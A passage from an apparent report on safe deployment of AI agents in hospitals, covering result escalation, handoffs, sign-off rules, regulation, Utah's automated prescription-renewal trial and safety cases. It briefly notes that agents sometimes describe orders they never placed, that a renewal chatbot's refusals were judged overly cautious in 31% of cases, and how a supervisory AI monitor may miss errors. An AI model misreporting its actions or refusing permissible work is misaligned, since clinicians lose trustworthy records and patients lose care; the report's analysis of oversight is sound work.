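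At 3:02, the potassium result is 6.7. The agent looks for a heart tracing and finds only a note reading "ECG done". It shouldn't assume that the tracing was normal or delay the call to search for it. It should tell the doctor that the potassium has risen from 6.0 to 6.7, that the sample was intact, and that the agent cannot find the tracing.

The doctor may be busy with another emergency. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that a night doctor covers more patients, doesn't know most of them and has less supervision. The handoff is therefore complete only when she replies, not when her phone receives the message. If she hasn't replied by 3:12, a timer should alert the nurse in charge, who can get a new tracing immediately. The timer should run separately from the agent so that it still works if the agent crashes. For the same reason,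 the laboratory should keep phoning dangerous results to the ward.

If treatment doesn't lower the patient's potassium, he may need dialysis. The agent can draft a summary for the kidney specialist on call, but the doctor should phone, because a written referral could go unread until morning.

Suppose the record system then goes down at 4 a.m. The ward staff need to know that the agent can no longer see new results. The agent's software could send a signal every minute, and a separate program could warn the staff when the signals stop. Such failures are common enough to plan for. In the Boston study, 5 of the 114 patients who started could not finish because of system failures.

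If the connection failed while the agent was sending an order, it may be unclear after a restart whether the order went through. Sending it again could give the man a second dose, so the agent has to check the record first.

### What structured handoffs achieve

Hospitals already have a well-studied format, I-PASS, for handoffs between doctors. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) lists its five parts, shown here as they might apply when the night doctor leaves at 8 a.m.

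| Part of I-PASS | For the man with pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Unstable |
| Patient summary | 72, pneumonia, potassium of 6.7 at 3 a.m. despite treatment |
| Action list | Read the potassium result due at 8:30 |
| Situational awareness and contingency planning | If it is 6.0 or above, repeat the tracing and call the kidney specialist |
| Synthesis by receiver | The day doctor repeats the plan in her own words |

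*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to use a standard handoff format. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes could have contributed to the drop in errors. But harm that staff could not have prevented barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 events per 100, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction in errors.

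Starmer and colleagues then extended the programme to 32 hospitals. Junior doctors reported 47% fewer harmful events from poor handoffs, and receivers gave a good synthesis in 83% of observed sessions, up from 31%. The fall in reported events is weaker evidence about harm, because the doctors knew about the programme and reported the events themselves. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that written handoffs were still better after 18 months, but readmissions had not changed significantly.

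None of these programmes involved an AI agent. An agent could easily fill in the written parts, but the synthesis needs more thought. A doctor can click "acknowledge" without understanding the message, so for a critical result the software could prompt her to choose or dictate her next step. When she hands a task to the agent, it should restate the task before starting so that she can correct a wrong patient or threshold.

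### Who owns a pending result

*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a child who reported pain when urinating the night before going home. The night doctor ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture grew bacteria, and nobody followed it up. Several days later, the child returned with a severe infection and needed intensive care before recovering fully.

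Krishnasamy and colleagues surveyed 25 senior doctors and fellows at their hospital. Eleven had missed a result in the past year, and another 11 were unsure whether they had. Only three said it was always or often clear who was responsible for results that arrived after discharge. Although the survey was small, the problem is widespread. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* cites a study in which 41% of patients left hospital with at least one result pending. About 9% of those results required action, and over 60% of the discharging physicians were unaware of them.

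Agents could cause more test results to be missed by drafting more test orders late in a hospital stay. *Critical Test Result Recall Supporting System (CTR RSS) Improves Follow-Up among Patients* reports that tests from the day of discharge accounted for 47% of missed results at a Sydney hospital. A doctor may also find it harder to remember a test that an agent suggested than one she thought of herself.

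Hospitals can start from existing rules on who follows up test results. According to the American Medical Association, the health system for US veterans makes the ordering clinician responsible for following up abnormal results unless another qualified clinician has the authority to do so. The Washington Medical Commission says a qualified person must take over when the ordering practitioner is unavailable. The Ontario Medical Association makes the physician who asks for an e-consult responsible for ordering and following up any tests the specialist recommends.

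If these rules were applied to agents, the clinician who signs an order would own its result, and ownership would pass to a colleague only when that colleague accepts it. The agent can track the result and send reminders, but it can't own the result, because a person has to examine the patient and answer for the decision. "Delegating action without delegating responsibility" was one theme that Mache and colleagues drew from their interviews with German clinicians.

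In Krishnasamy's survey, 68% of the junior doctors wanted responsibility for these results to be shared, compared with 32% of the senior group. Shared responsibility protects against one person's absence, but it also lets everyone assume that a colleague has dealt with the result. A hospital can get most of the benefit by keeping a shared list and naming one person responsible for it on each shift.

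Reminders alone are a weaker remedy. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* found support for checklists, templates and email notices, but it describes emails as raising awareness of results, which doesn't ensure that a doctor acts on them. At Krishnasamy's hospital, staff took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as done, and departmental averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days. A hospital should measure its own delays before it installs an agent.

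### When an agent should interrupt someone

An agent that watches results needs an escalation threshold, the level of concern at which it calls a person. If missing a dangerous result is k times as bad as making a needless call, and p is the probability that the result is dangerous, the agent should call when:

p × k > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless call to a doctor, the agent should call whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. But at exactly 1%, 99 out of 100 calls would be needless. This calculation ignores the effect of each call on later ones, and a doctor who has had 99 needless calls will probably answer the next one more slowly.

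The hospital therefore needs to consider the agent and the doctor together. If the agent escalates a share s of dangerous results, and a doctor acts in time on a share r of those, then the share of dangerous results that get timely action is s × r. These invented figures show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Calls per night | Dangerous results escalated (s) | Acted on in time (r) | Overall (s × r) |
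|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Medium | 8 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| High | 2 | 60% | 98% | 59% |

The most sensitive agent does worst at handing results to doctors, because it sends them the most alerts. In Krishnasamy's survey, all 11 doctors who had missed a result said there were too many alerts to focus on the important ones, compared with 8 of the other 14. This doesn't prove the alerts caused the misses, since doctors who missed a result have a reason to blame the alerts.

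Even the medium threshold leaves almost one in five dangerous results without timely action, so a hospital shouldn't rely on a single threshold. It can reserve phone calls for results that can't wait and put the rest on a list for the morning. It can also take the patient's circumstances into account, since a potassium of 5.8 may be usual for a patient on dialysis but is alarming in someone who had 4.2 yesterday. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) argues that alerts with fixed thresholds often miss such circumstances and contribute to alert fatigue.

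An agent that can read the trend in a patient's results could spare the doctor many calls, but it could also suppress an urgent one. For the most dangerous values, a fixed rule should trigger the call whatever the agent concludes. If the hospital sets the limit for potassium at 6.5 mmol/L, the agent can add a call for a lower value but can't cancel the call for 6.7. Staff also need to check a sample of the results that the agent did not escalate, because the calls alone don't show how often it misses a dangerous result.

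### AMIE with guardrails

An agent can also complete a whole task and pass it to a physician for later review. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested this with a version of AMIE called g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history but is not allowed to give individual advice. One model generates the questions. Another checks each reply for a diagnosis or recommendation and can have it rewritten up to three times before the patient sees it. A third drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

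The physician sees the draft beside the full conversation and can edit every part of the note. She then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Nothing reaches the patient until she decides, and she doesn't have to be online during the conversation.

The researchers used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE.

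| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The comparison gave g-AMIE an advantage. Doctors normally give advice as they talk, and those in the study had no training in withholding it or in consulting by text. A language model can also write a long note in almost no time. The results therefore support the claim that this division of work is possible more strongly than the claim that g-AMIE takes better histories than doctors do in practice.

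Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier study spent conducting a full consultation by text. But the reviewers found editing mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. They also spent slightly more time on its cases than on those handled by the clinicians.

The physician's review did not reliably improve the result. The edits made the diagnoses worse in 21.7% of g-AMIE's cases and better in only 6.7%. In 43.3% of cases, independent physicians judged that the reviewer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately. Some of this may reflect disagreement between doctors, and a good draft is easier to worsen than to improve. Reviewers did consistently correct invented details, and their edits improved the follow-up plans.

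Several reviewers wanted the review screen to let them phone the patient, schedule tests or call an ambulance, as well as approve a message or request a follow-up. A hospital that builds such a screen should include these options, because a doctor who spots an emergency needs to be able to act on it from there.

In the Boston study of AMIE, a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if she saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked. No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of necessary stops could still be about 3%. Supervisors stepped in with a remark three times, once to correct AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future.

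The weak point was the next handoff, in which research staff emailed each transcript and summary to the clinician who would see the patient. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, the clinician reported having had no chance to read them. The surveys covered only 61% of visits, so the true share could be higher or lower. Even an excellent history-taking agent could be of no use in about a quarter of visits if the history reaches the clinician too late.

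Some systems fall between live and delayed review. The Boston paper describes Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health. A physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. Such a deadline limits how long a mistake can go uncorrected, but meeting it requires enough physicians.

### Whether a second AI can supervise the first

No hospital has enough physicians to watch every step an agent takes, so developers are building AI systems to supervise other AI systems. The largest public test is ADVOCATE, a heart disease programme that the US health research agency ARPA-H announced in January 2026, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). The programme aims to build an agent that can adjust heart failure patients' medicines between visits, and a separate agent to supervise it.

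ARPA-H has awarded the contracts for the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Three companies are building patient-facing agents, and Stanford University is building the supervisor. Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the last: a filter for unusual behaviour, a set of rules, and an AI auditor that investigates in depth and gives reasons for each claim. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the systems in hospitals and clinics, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University will evaluate them independently. The companies have 24 months to submit their agents to the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator.

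The programme is too new to have results, but its manager told Fierce Healthcare that he expects the supervisor to be the harder part (*The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*). Checking in stages makes it practical to screen everything, but if only suspicious cases move on, a mistake that the early stages pass never reaches the auditor. For example, a filter might not flag an ordinary-looking dose based on last month's kidney result. If the supervisor uses a model similar to the agent's, it may also miss the errors that the agent misses.

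Another ADVOCATE team, Updoc, instead has clinicians write rules, and software checks every action its agent proposes against approved protocols before carrying it out. These rules don't share the model's blind spots, but they cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

A supervisory agent is most useful as an extra check that can pause an action and call a person. This check adds another handoff, with its own threshold and false alarms. Before relying on the agent, a hospital should measure how many known mistakes it catches and how often it interrupts without cause.

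### The record each handoff should leave

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that agents increase the need for auditability, bounded permissions, error recovery and human escalation. For each handoff, the hospital should be able to reconstruct what the agent saw, did and proposed, and who made the decision.

| Time | Type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
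| 3:02 | Saw | Potassium 6.7, sample intact; 6.0 the previous evening; note of a heart tracing |
| 3:02 | Did | Searched for the tracing and found none; called the covering doctor |
| 3:03 | Proposed | Draft order for an urgent heart tracing |
| 3:12 | Did | No reply from the doctor; timer alerted the nurse in charge |
| 3:14 | Decided | Covering doctor replied, signed the order and went to the patient |

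The software around the agent should write this log, because agents sometimes describe orders they never placed. The log should also keep a copy of the data the agent read, rather than a link to the chart. If the laboratory corrects the 6.7 to 5.7 the next day, the link would show only the corrected value, and the call would look like a mistake.

The log also has to identify the model and the instructions it was given. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. If a hospital made the same change without recording it, nobody could tell whether a later rise in errors came from the new model.

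Besides the name of the clinician who approved the agent's draft, the log should keep the draft itself, the signed version, the time she opened the draft and the supporting results she viewed. It should also include failed calls, expired timers and results that the agent chose not to escalate, because a hospital needs these cases when it adjusts a threshold. Most of this detail would clutter the chart, so the next doctor should see a short entry with the result, the decision and the name of the person now responsible.

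## Which actions may go ahead without sign-off

Sign-off takes a clinician's time, makes the patient wait and catches only some errors. Most people wouldn't demand it for an appointment reminder but would for a blood thinner. Many of the actions a hospital might give an agent fall between these two, so the hospital needs a way to sort them.

### Sorting ten actions

Whether an action may go ahead without sign-off depends mostly on how much harm it could do if wrong, whether someone can reverse it, how soon the harm would occur, and whether anyone involved later would notice the mistake. The table applies these criteria to the man with pneumonia. The last column is a judgement, and another hospital could reasonably decide differently.

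| Action | Worst likely harm | Reversible? | Time before harm | Who might notice | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a doctor of an unread result | A wasted minute | Yes | None | The doctor | Act |
| Book a slot once the clinic accepts him | A late appointment | Yes | Weeks | The patient | Act |
| Order a heart tracing for high potassium | A needless tracing | No, but trivial | None | The nurse | Act under a protocol |
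| Repeat a raised potassium test | A needless needle | No, but minor | Minutes | The nurse | Act under a protocol |
| Cancel a test that looks like a duplicate | A missed diagnosis | If noticed in time | Hours to weeks | Possibly nobody | Draft |
| Send a routine kidney referral | A dangerous delay | If noticed in time | Weeks | The triage nurse, unless the letter omits the key fact | Draft |
| Renew a blood pressure medicine | High potassium, kidney damage | Partly | Days to weeks | The pharmacist | Draft |
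| Raise the dose of a diuretic | Dehydration, kidney damage | Partly | Days | The pharmacist or nurse | Draft |
| Order a CT scan with injected dye | A severe allergic reaction | No | Minutes | Radiology staff | Draft |
| Start a blood thinner | Fatal bleeding | Partly | Hours to days | The pharmacist or nurse | Draft, with a pharmacist's check |

A simple calculation shows why the same agent might need sign-off for one action and not another. As before, e is the share of drafts that are wrong and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches. If H is the harm done by a wrong order and D is the cost of making each order wait for review, sign-off is worth having when:

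e × c × H > D

If 4% of drafted orders are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, sign-off stops one wrong order for every 50 drafts reviewed. Making 50 patients wait is easily worth it for blood thinners, because a wrong order could kill someone. The wait is harder to justify for repeat potassium tests, where sign-off would spare one patient an unnecessary blood draw.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for medicines, in which the amount of human review rises with how severe the possible harm is, how hard it is to reverse, and how much monitoring the treatment needs. Monitoring is a useful addition to the four criteria because a drug that requires regular blood tests creates work long after it is ordered.

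Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues agree with the table about blood thinners, which they list with insulin, opioids and chemotherapy among the treatments that AI should not start, stop or substantially change on its own. Their scheme is stricter than the table about low-risk work, because a pharmacist would still review the output when an agent summarises a medication history or looks for duplicates. They describe the scheme as their own proposal, and nobody has tested it prospectively.

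### Where the criteria conflict

Some cheap, harmless tests lead to expensive, risky ones. D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out clots, would easily pass all four criteria. But pneumonia and old age both raise D-dimer, so the man's result would probably be abnormal even if he had no clot. A doctor might then order a CT scan with injected dye, which doctors try to avoid when a patient's kidneys are failing. A hospital should therefore judge a test together with whatever staff usually do about an abnormal result, which means D-dimer needs sign-off.

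Urgency is a reason both for and against letting an agent act without sign-off. If a patient's potassium is 6.7 mmol/L at 3 a.m., waiting ten minutes for a doctor could be dangerous, but the wrong treatment could harm the patient before anyone noticed. The agent can reasonably order an ECG at once, since the test only gathers information, and leave the treatment to the doctor.

The agent can flag an apparent duplicate test without sign-off and leave a person to cancel it. Cancelling a real duplicate can spare the patient a needle, but if the agent is wrong, no result will arrive to reveal the mistake.

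An agent allowed to act without sign-off still needs a limit on how many orders it can place, per patient and per hour. One needless potassium test does little harm, but 200 in a night could delay urgent samples.

### Standing orders

Hospitals already let staff act without a doctor's decision about each patient. Under a standing order, a nurse can repeat an abnormal potassium test or remove a urinary catheter when the patient meets written criteria. Pharmacists in many hospitals adjust doses of the blood thinner warfarin by protocol. In the UK, a patient group direction lets named types of professional supply a medicine to any patient who fits its criteria. Many laboratories automatically run a second thyroid test on the same blood whenever the first is abnormal.

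Pharmacists can also renew some medicines without reaching the prescriber. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), most American states allow this for long-term medicines that are not controlled drugs. In Utah, a pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth, or the quantity last dispensed, if the patient is taking the medicine and the pharmacy has the prescription on file.

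Like a nurse working under a standing order, an agent acts within limits that someone else has set. But the nurse can see the patient, has a licence she can lose, and can recognise when a patient doesn't fit the protocol. CliniCARE-Bench showed that agents, by contrast, often fail to notice when a record can't settle a question. A fault in an agent can also affect every patient in the hospital on the same night, whereas a nurse who misreads a protocol affects her own patients.

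Protocols also weaken part of the case for using an agent. If the hospital can write the criteria as a fixed rule, ordinary software can apply them more predictably, as it already does in laboratories. An agent is useful when the reason to make an exception is in free text, such as a letter mentioning that a patient's potassium is always high, but it is also most likely to miss something there.

### Who may give an order in the United States

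State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). State law also determines what each profession may order, and hospitals can restrict this further.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, also sets conditions that hospitals must meet to be paid. One is that the practitioner who gives an order must promptly date and time it, and authenticate it with a signature or an electronic equivalent. Another practitioner can do this if they are responsible for the patient and authorized to write orders.

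Medicare's conditions allow hospitals to use standing orders if the medical staff and the nursing and pharmacy leaders approve them, base them on recognised guidelines and review them regularly. A nurse can act first, but a practitioner must still authenticate each resulting order.

A hospital might try to fit an agent into this arrangement. The medical staff would approve a protocol for repeating potassium tests, the agent would start it, and the doctor would sign afterwards. This is much easier to defend for a fixed set of tests than for medicines. But the conditions predate such agents, and it is unclear whether every state would accept software in the nurse's place, so a hospital should get legal advice before relying on this approach.

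### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA regulates medical software, but a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
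- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA relaxed its interpretation of this law on 6 January 2026. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software just because it offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Goodman and Morgan (2026) write in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting.

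An agent that reads a radiologist's report and suggests a follow-up scan may qualify for the decision support exemption, but an agent that interprets the X-ray itself doesn't, and neither does a specialised imaging model that it calls. An agent that makes a clinical decision and places the order itself doesn't qualify either, because no professional reviews its recommendation before it takes effect. Software that only schedules appointments falls under a separate exemption for administrative work.

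The fourth condition covers what the software allows clinicians to do, whether or not they do it. An agent could display all of its evidence and meet the condition even if the doctor signs without looking at it. A hospital therefore can't treat an exemption as evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

The FDA may not act even when a system falls outside the exemption. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's trial of automated renewals. By contrast, the companies in the federal ADVOCATE programme are expected to submit their heart failure agents to the FDA.

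### Europe and the UK

EU device law places software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body must assess this software before it is sold. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this assessment, including designing the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias.

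The AI Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. Either way, they do not yet apply in December 2026, but the device rules already do.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulator, the MHRA, treats AI with a medical purpose as a medical device under regulations from 2002. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. NHS organisations must also follow separate clinical safety standards.

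Some British limits on agents come from other laws. Under the rules on medical radiation, only a registered health professional can refer a patient for an X-ray or CT scan. An agent can draft the request but can't be the referrer, however well it performs.

### Utah's trial of automated renewals

Utah has gone further than most places in preparing to let AI act on its own. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic's chatbot. The trial takes place outside hospitals, but it is a rare public test of removing sign-off in stages.

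In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to take enforcement action over the prescription renewals as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The promise, which is not a licence for the software, also covers physicians whose names appear on the prescriptions but who never deal with the patient.

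The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her old prescription. The software then searches Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. The patient answers questions about whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The software then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

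The agreement sets out three phases of review:

| Phase | Renewals covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the review of the first 250 renewals as applying to each group of medicines. The list has about 190 medicines, so if the 250 instead cover all of them together, physicians would review an average of just over one renewal per medicine before phase two. Even if they found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

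Phase three would often miss rare errors. If the software made 1,000 renewals a month and 5 were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all five in about three months out of four.

### What the trial has found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of the software's refusals to renew overly cautious.

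The 97% figure is generous because only renewals that failed the first review got a second one, which gave them another chance to pass. The reviewers, Doctronic's own physicians, also judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. But according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, so some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between doctors.

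Utah has since set a stricter standard for another company, Legion, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's software must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would meet neither threshold, although the two services cover different medicines.

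More recent figures are less favorable. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites an investigation the radio station KUER published in October. Some of the rest may have failed an identity check or involved a medicine that isn't on the list. Both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern in 13 of the reviewed renewals, which is about 0.6% of all requests but more than 2% of those the AI completed.

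Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Utah is now checking the company's data with the help of 10 volunteer clinicians. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

After seven months, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the published agreement rates come from software that drafts renewals for a doctor to sign. Those rates are weak evidence about what will happen when renewals go through without a doctor's approval.

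Utah is expanding its trials of AI in health care. In October, it launched new ones, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists four companies and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the medicines on Doctronic's list low risk but warns that permission for one use of AI can quickly lead to permission for many.

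### What the software can't see

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial, which they had learned of only after it started. They argued that every prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment and that, without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). It also pointed out that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch.

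The most serious criticism is that the software may lack data it needs. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," and they found no evidence in public documents that the software can access laboratory results or doctors' notes.

Suppose the man with pneumonia had been taking enalapril, which is closely related to ramipril and is on Doctronic's list. The ward doctor stopped it because his potassium was high, but he still has the bottle at home, and the dispensing record may show the prescription as current. The software asks about recent illness, so he may mention his hospital stay. If he doesn't, it could renew the medicine that helped put his heart at risk.

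The state accepts much of this criticism in its memorandum, including that past records matter most in long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic treats. It still advises against requiring access to records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might be excluded. Instead, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and would note why any declined.

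The memorandum also argues that compulsory access to records would add little safety, because the list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. But it recommends removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring recent blood tests for three blood thinners and a diuretic on the list. If those medicines need blood tests, the original list had not excluded all the risky ones. The state has since removed one drug and tightened its requirements on records.

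### Should AI be allowed to prescribe alone?

Supporters of automated renewals argue first that delays harm patients. In Utah, a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and all but five counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

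Automated renewal could prevent only some of those deaths. People also stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that figure includes patients who can't afford the medicine. Some patients who run out can already get an emergency supply from a pharmacist. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the service may exclude people who struggle with technology and doesn't help patients who discover at the pharmacy counter that their prescription has lapsed.

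Supporters make a stronger case when they compare the software with ordinary practice. A covering doctor often approves renewals from a queue, with little review of recent tests. Good national data on this are lacking, according to the memorandum, but it would be unfair to compare the software with an ideal consultation that many patients don't get.

Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that current evidence doesn't justify autonomous prescribing. Good results in simulations don't show that a system will be safe in a hospital with different medicines in stock, different protocols and incomplete records. They want each hospital to test a system prospectively, measuring patient harm and delays as well as how often clinicians agree with it.

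This argument is strong for starting a medicine or changing a dose, where the agent has to consider the patient's whole condition. It is weaker for renewing an unchanged dose of a low-risk medicine, which isn't among the decisions they say need the strictest review. They recognise that their remedy has a weakness, because a pharmacist who must check hundreds of AI recommendations on top of her other work may end up approving them by habit. So they want hospitals to give pharmacists protected time and the authority to suspend a system, but many hospitals are short of pharmacists as well as doctors.

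Removing the reviewer doesn't solve this problem, because the agent must then decide when to call a person. Goodman and Morgan compare this kind of oversight to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They point out that AI is much worse at recognising its limits than at answering medical questions.

Unlike Doctronic's agent, a hospital's own agent could check the man's potassium and read his discharge summary before renewing anything. That makes its renewals a more promising candidate for automation, but the hospital would need its own evidence. It could start with a few low-risk medicines and have fixed software block any renewal without a recent kidney result. It could then randomly assign patients to automated or ordinary renewal and compare how many run out of medicine, how many have side effects, and how many continue a drug that someone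 should have stopped.

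## Building the safety case

Even after a trial, a hospital has to explain why the results justify switching an agent on, and it does this in a safety case. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers have since written them for cars, high-rise buildings and healthcare systems. They begin a case when development starts and revise it until the system goes out of use.

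### The parts of a safety case

A safety case might claim that an agent will not order a blood test in the wrong patient's chart. The context is the ward and software version the claim covers. The argument is the reason to believe the claim: a doctor opens a chart before calling the agent, and ordinary software copies the patient number from that chart and blocks the agent from using any other. The evidence might be a test in which engineers tried 500 times to make the agent write to another chart and failed every time.

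The argument also assumes that the doctor opened the right chart. Some doubt remains because the engineers may not have tested the situations that will cause errors in practice, such as a doctor working with two charts in separate windows.

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method that places defeaters in the argument next to the claims they threaten. In its example, which concerns AI and cyberattacks, one possible defeater is that the case considers only financial harm. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top, so a reviewer can trace which claims fail if a piece of evidence is wrong.

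### England's two standards

England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. A manufacturer has to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital then makes its own assessment, because the manufacturer doesn't know how a particular ward works.

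The central document is the hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires it to record each hazard from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the clinical safety officer may run workshops to find hazards and judges whether the evidence shows that a risk is under control. The *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) of ELFT, an NHS trust in East London, calls for the officer to be an experienced clinician with a current professional registration.

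The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018, before hospitals had language models. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that focus groups in 2025 found gaps including AI governance and monitoring after installation. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

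Health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Changes to the law since July 2025 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. A hospital could currently follow both standards without learning how to test an agent.

### York's methods for AI

Researchers at the University of York developed the AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The developer starts with the hazards of the whole system, works out what the model must do to control them, and then gathers evidence on the training data, the training itself, the tests and the deployment. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) is a safety assurance case study of the AI Clinician, a system for sepsis treatment.

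NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* describes a clinical pathway as a combination of technology, health professionals and information. A hazard can therefore arise even if the model works, for example when a correct draft is sent to a doctor who has gone home.

AMLAS suits a purpose-built imaging model better than an agent, because a hospital that buys access to a language model can't inspect its training data. York's later "BIG argument" (2025) also covers general-purpose models and treats the model as one part of a larger system. The university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy also runs SCAIL, which evaluates how people, technology and organisations work together. A hospital that buys in a model has to get most of its evidence from tests of the larger system.

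### A case for one ward

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to draft orders for repeat blood tests on the ward where the man with pneumonia is staying. The figures in this example are invented.

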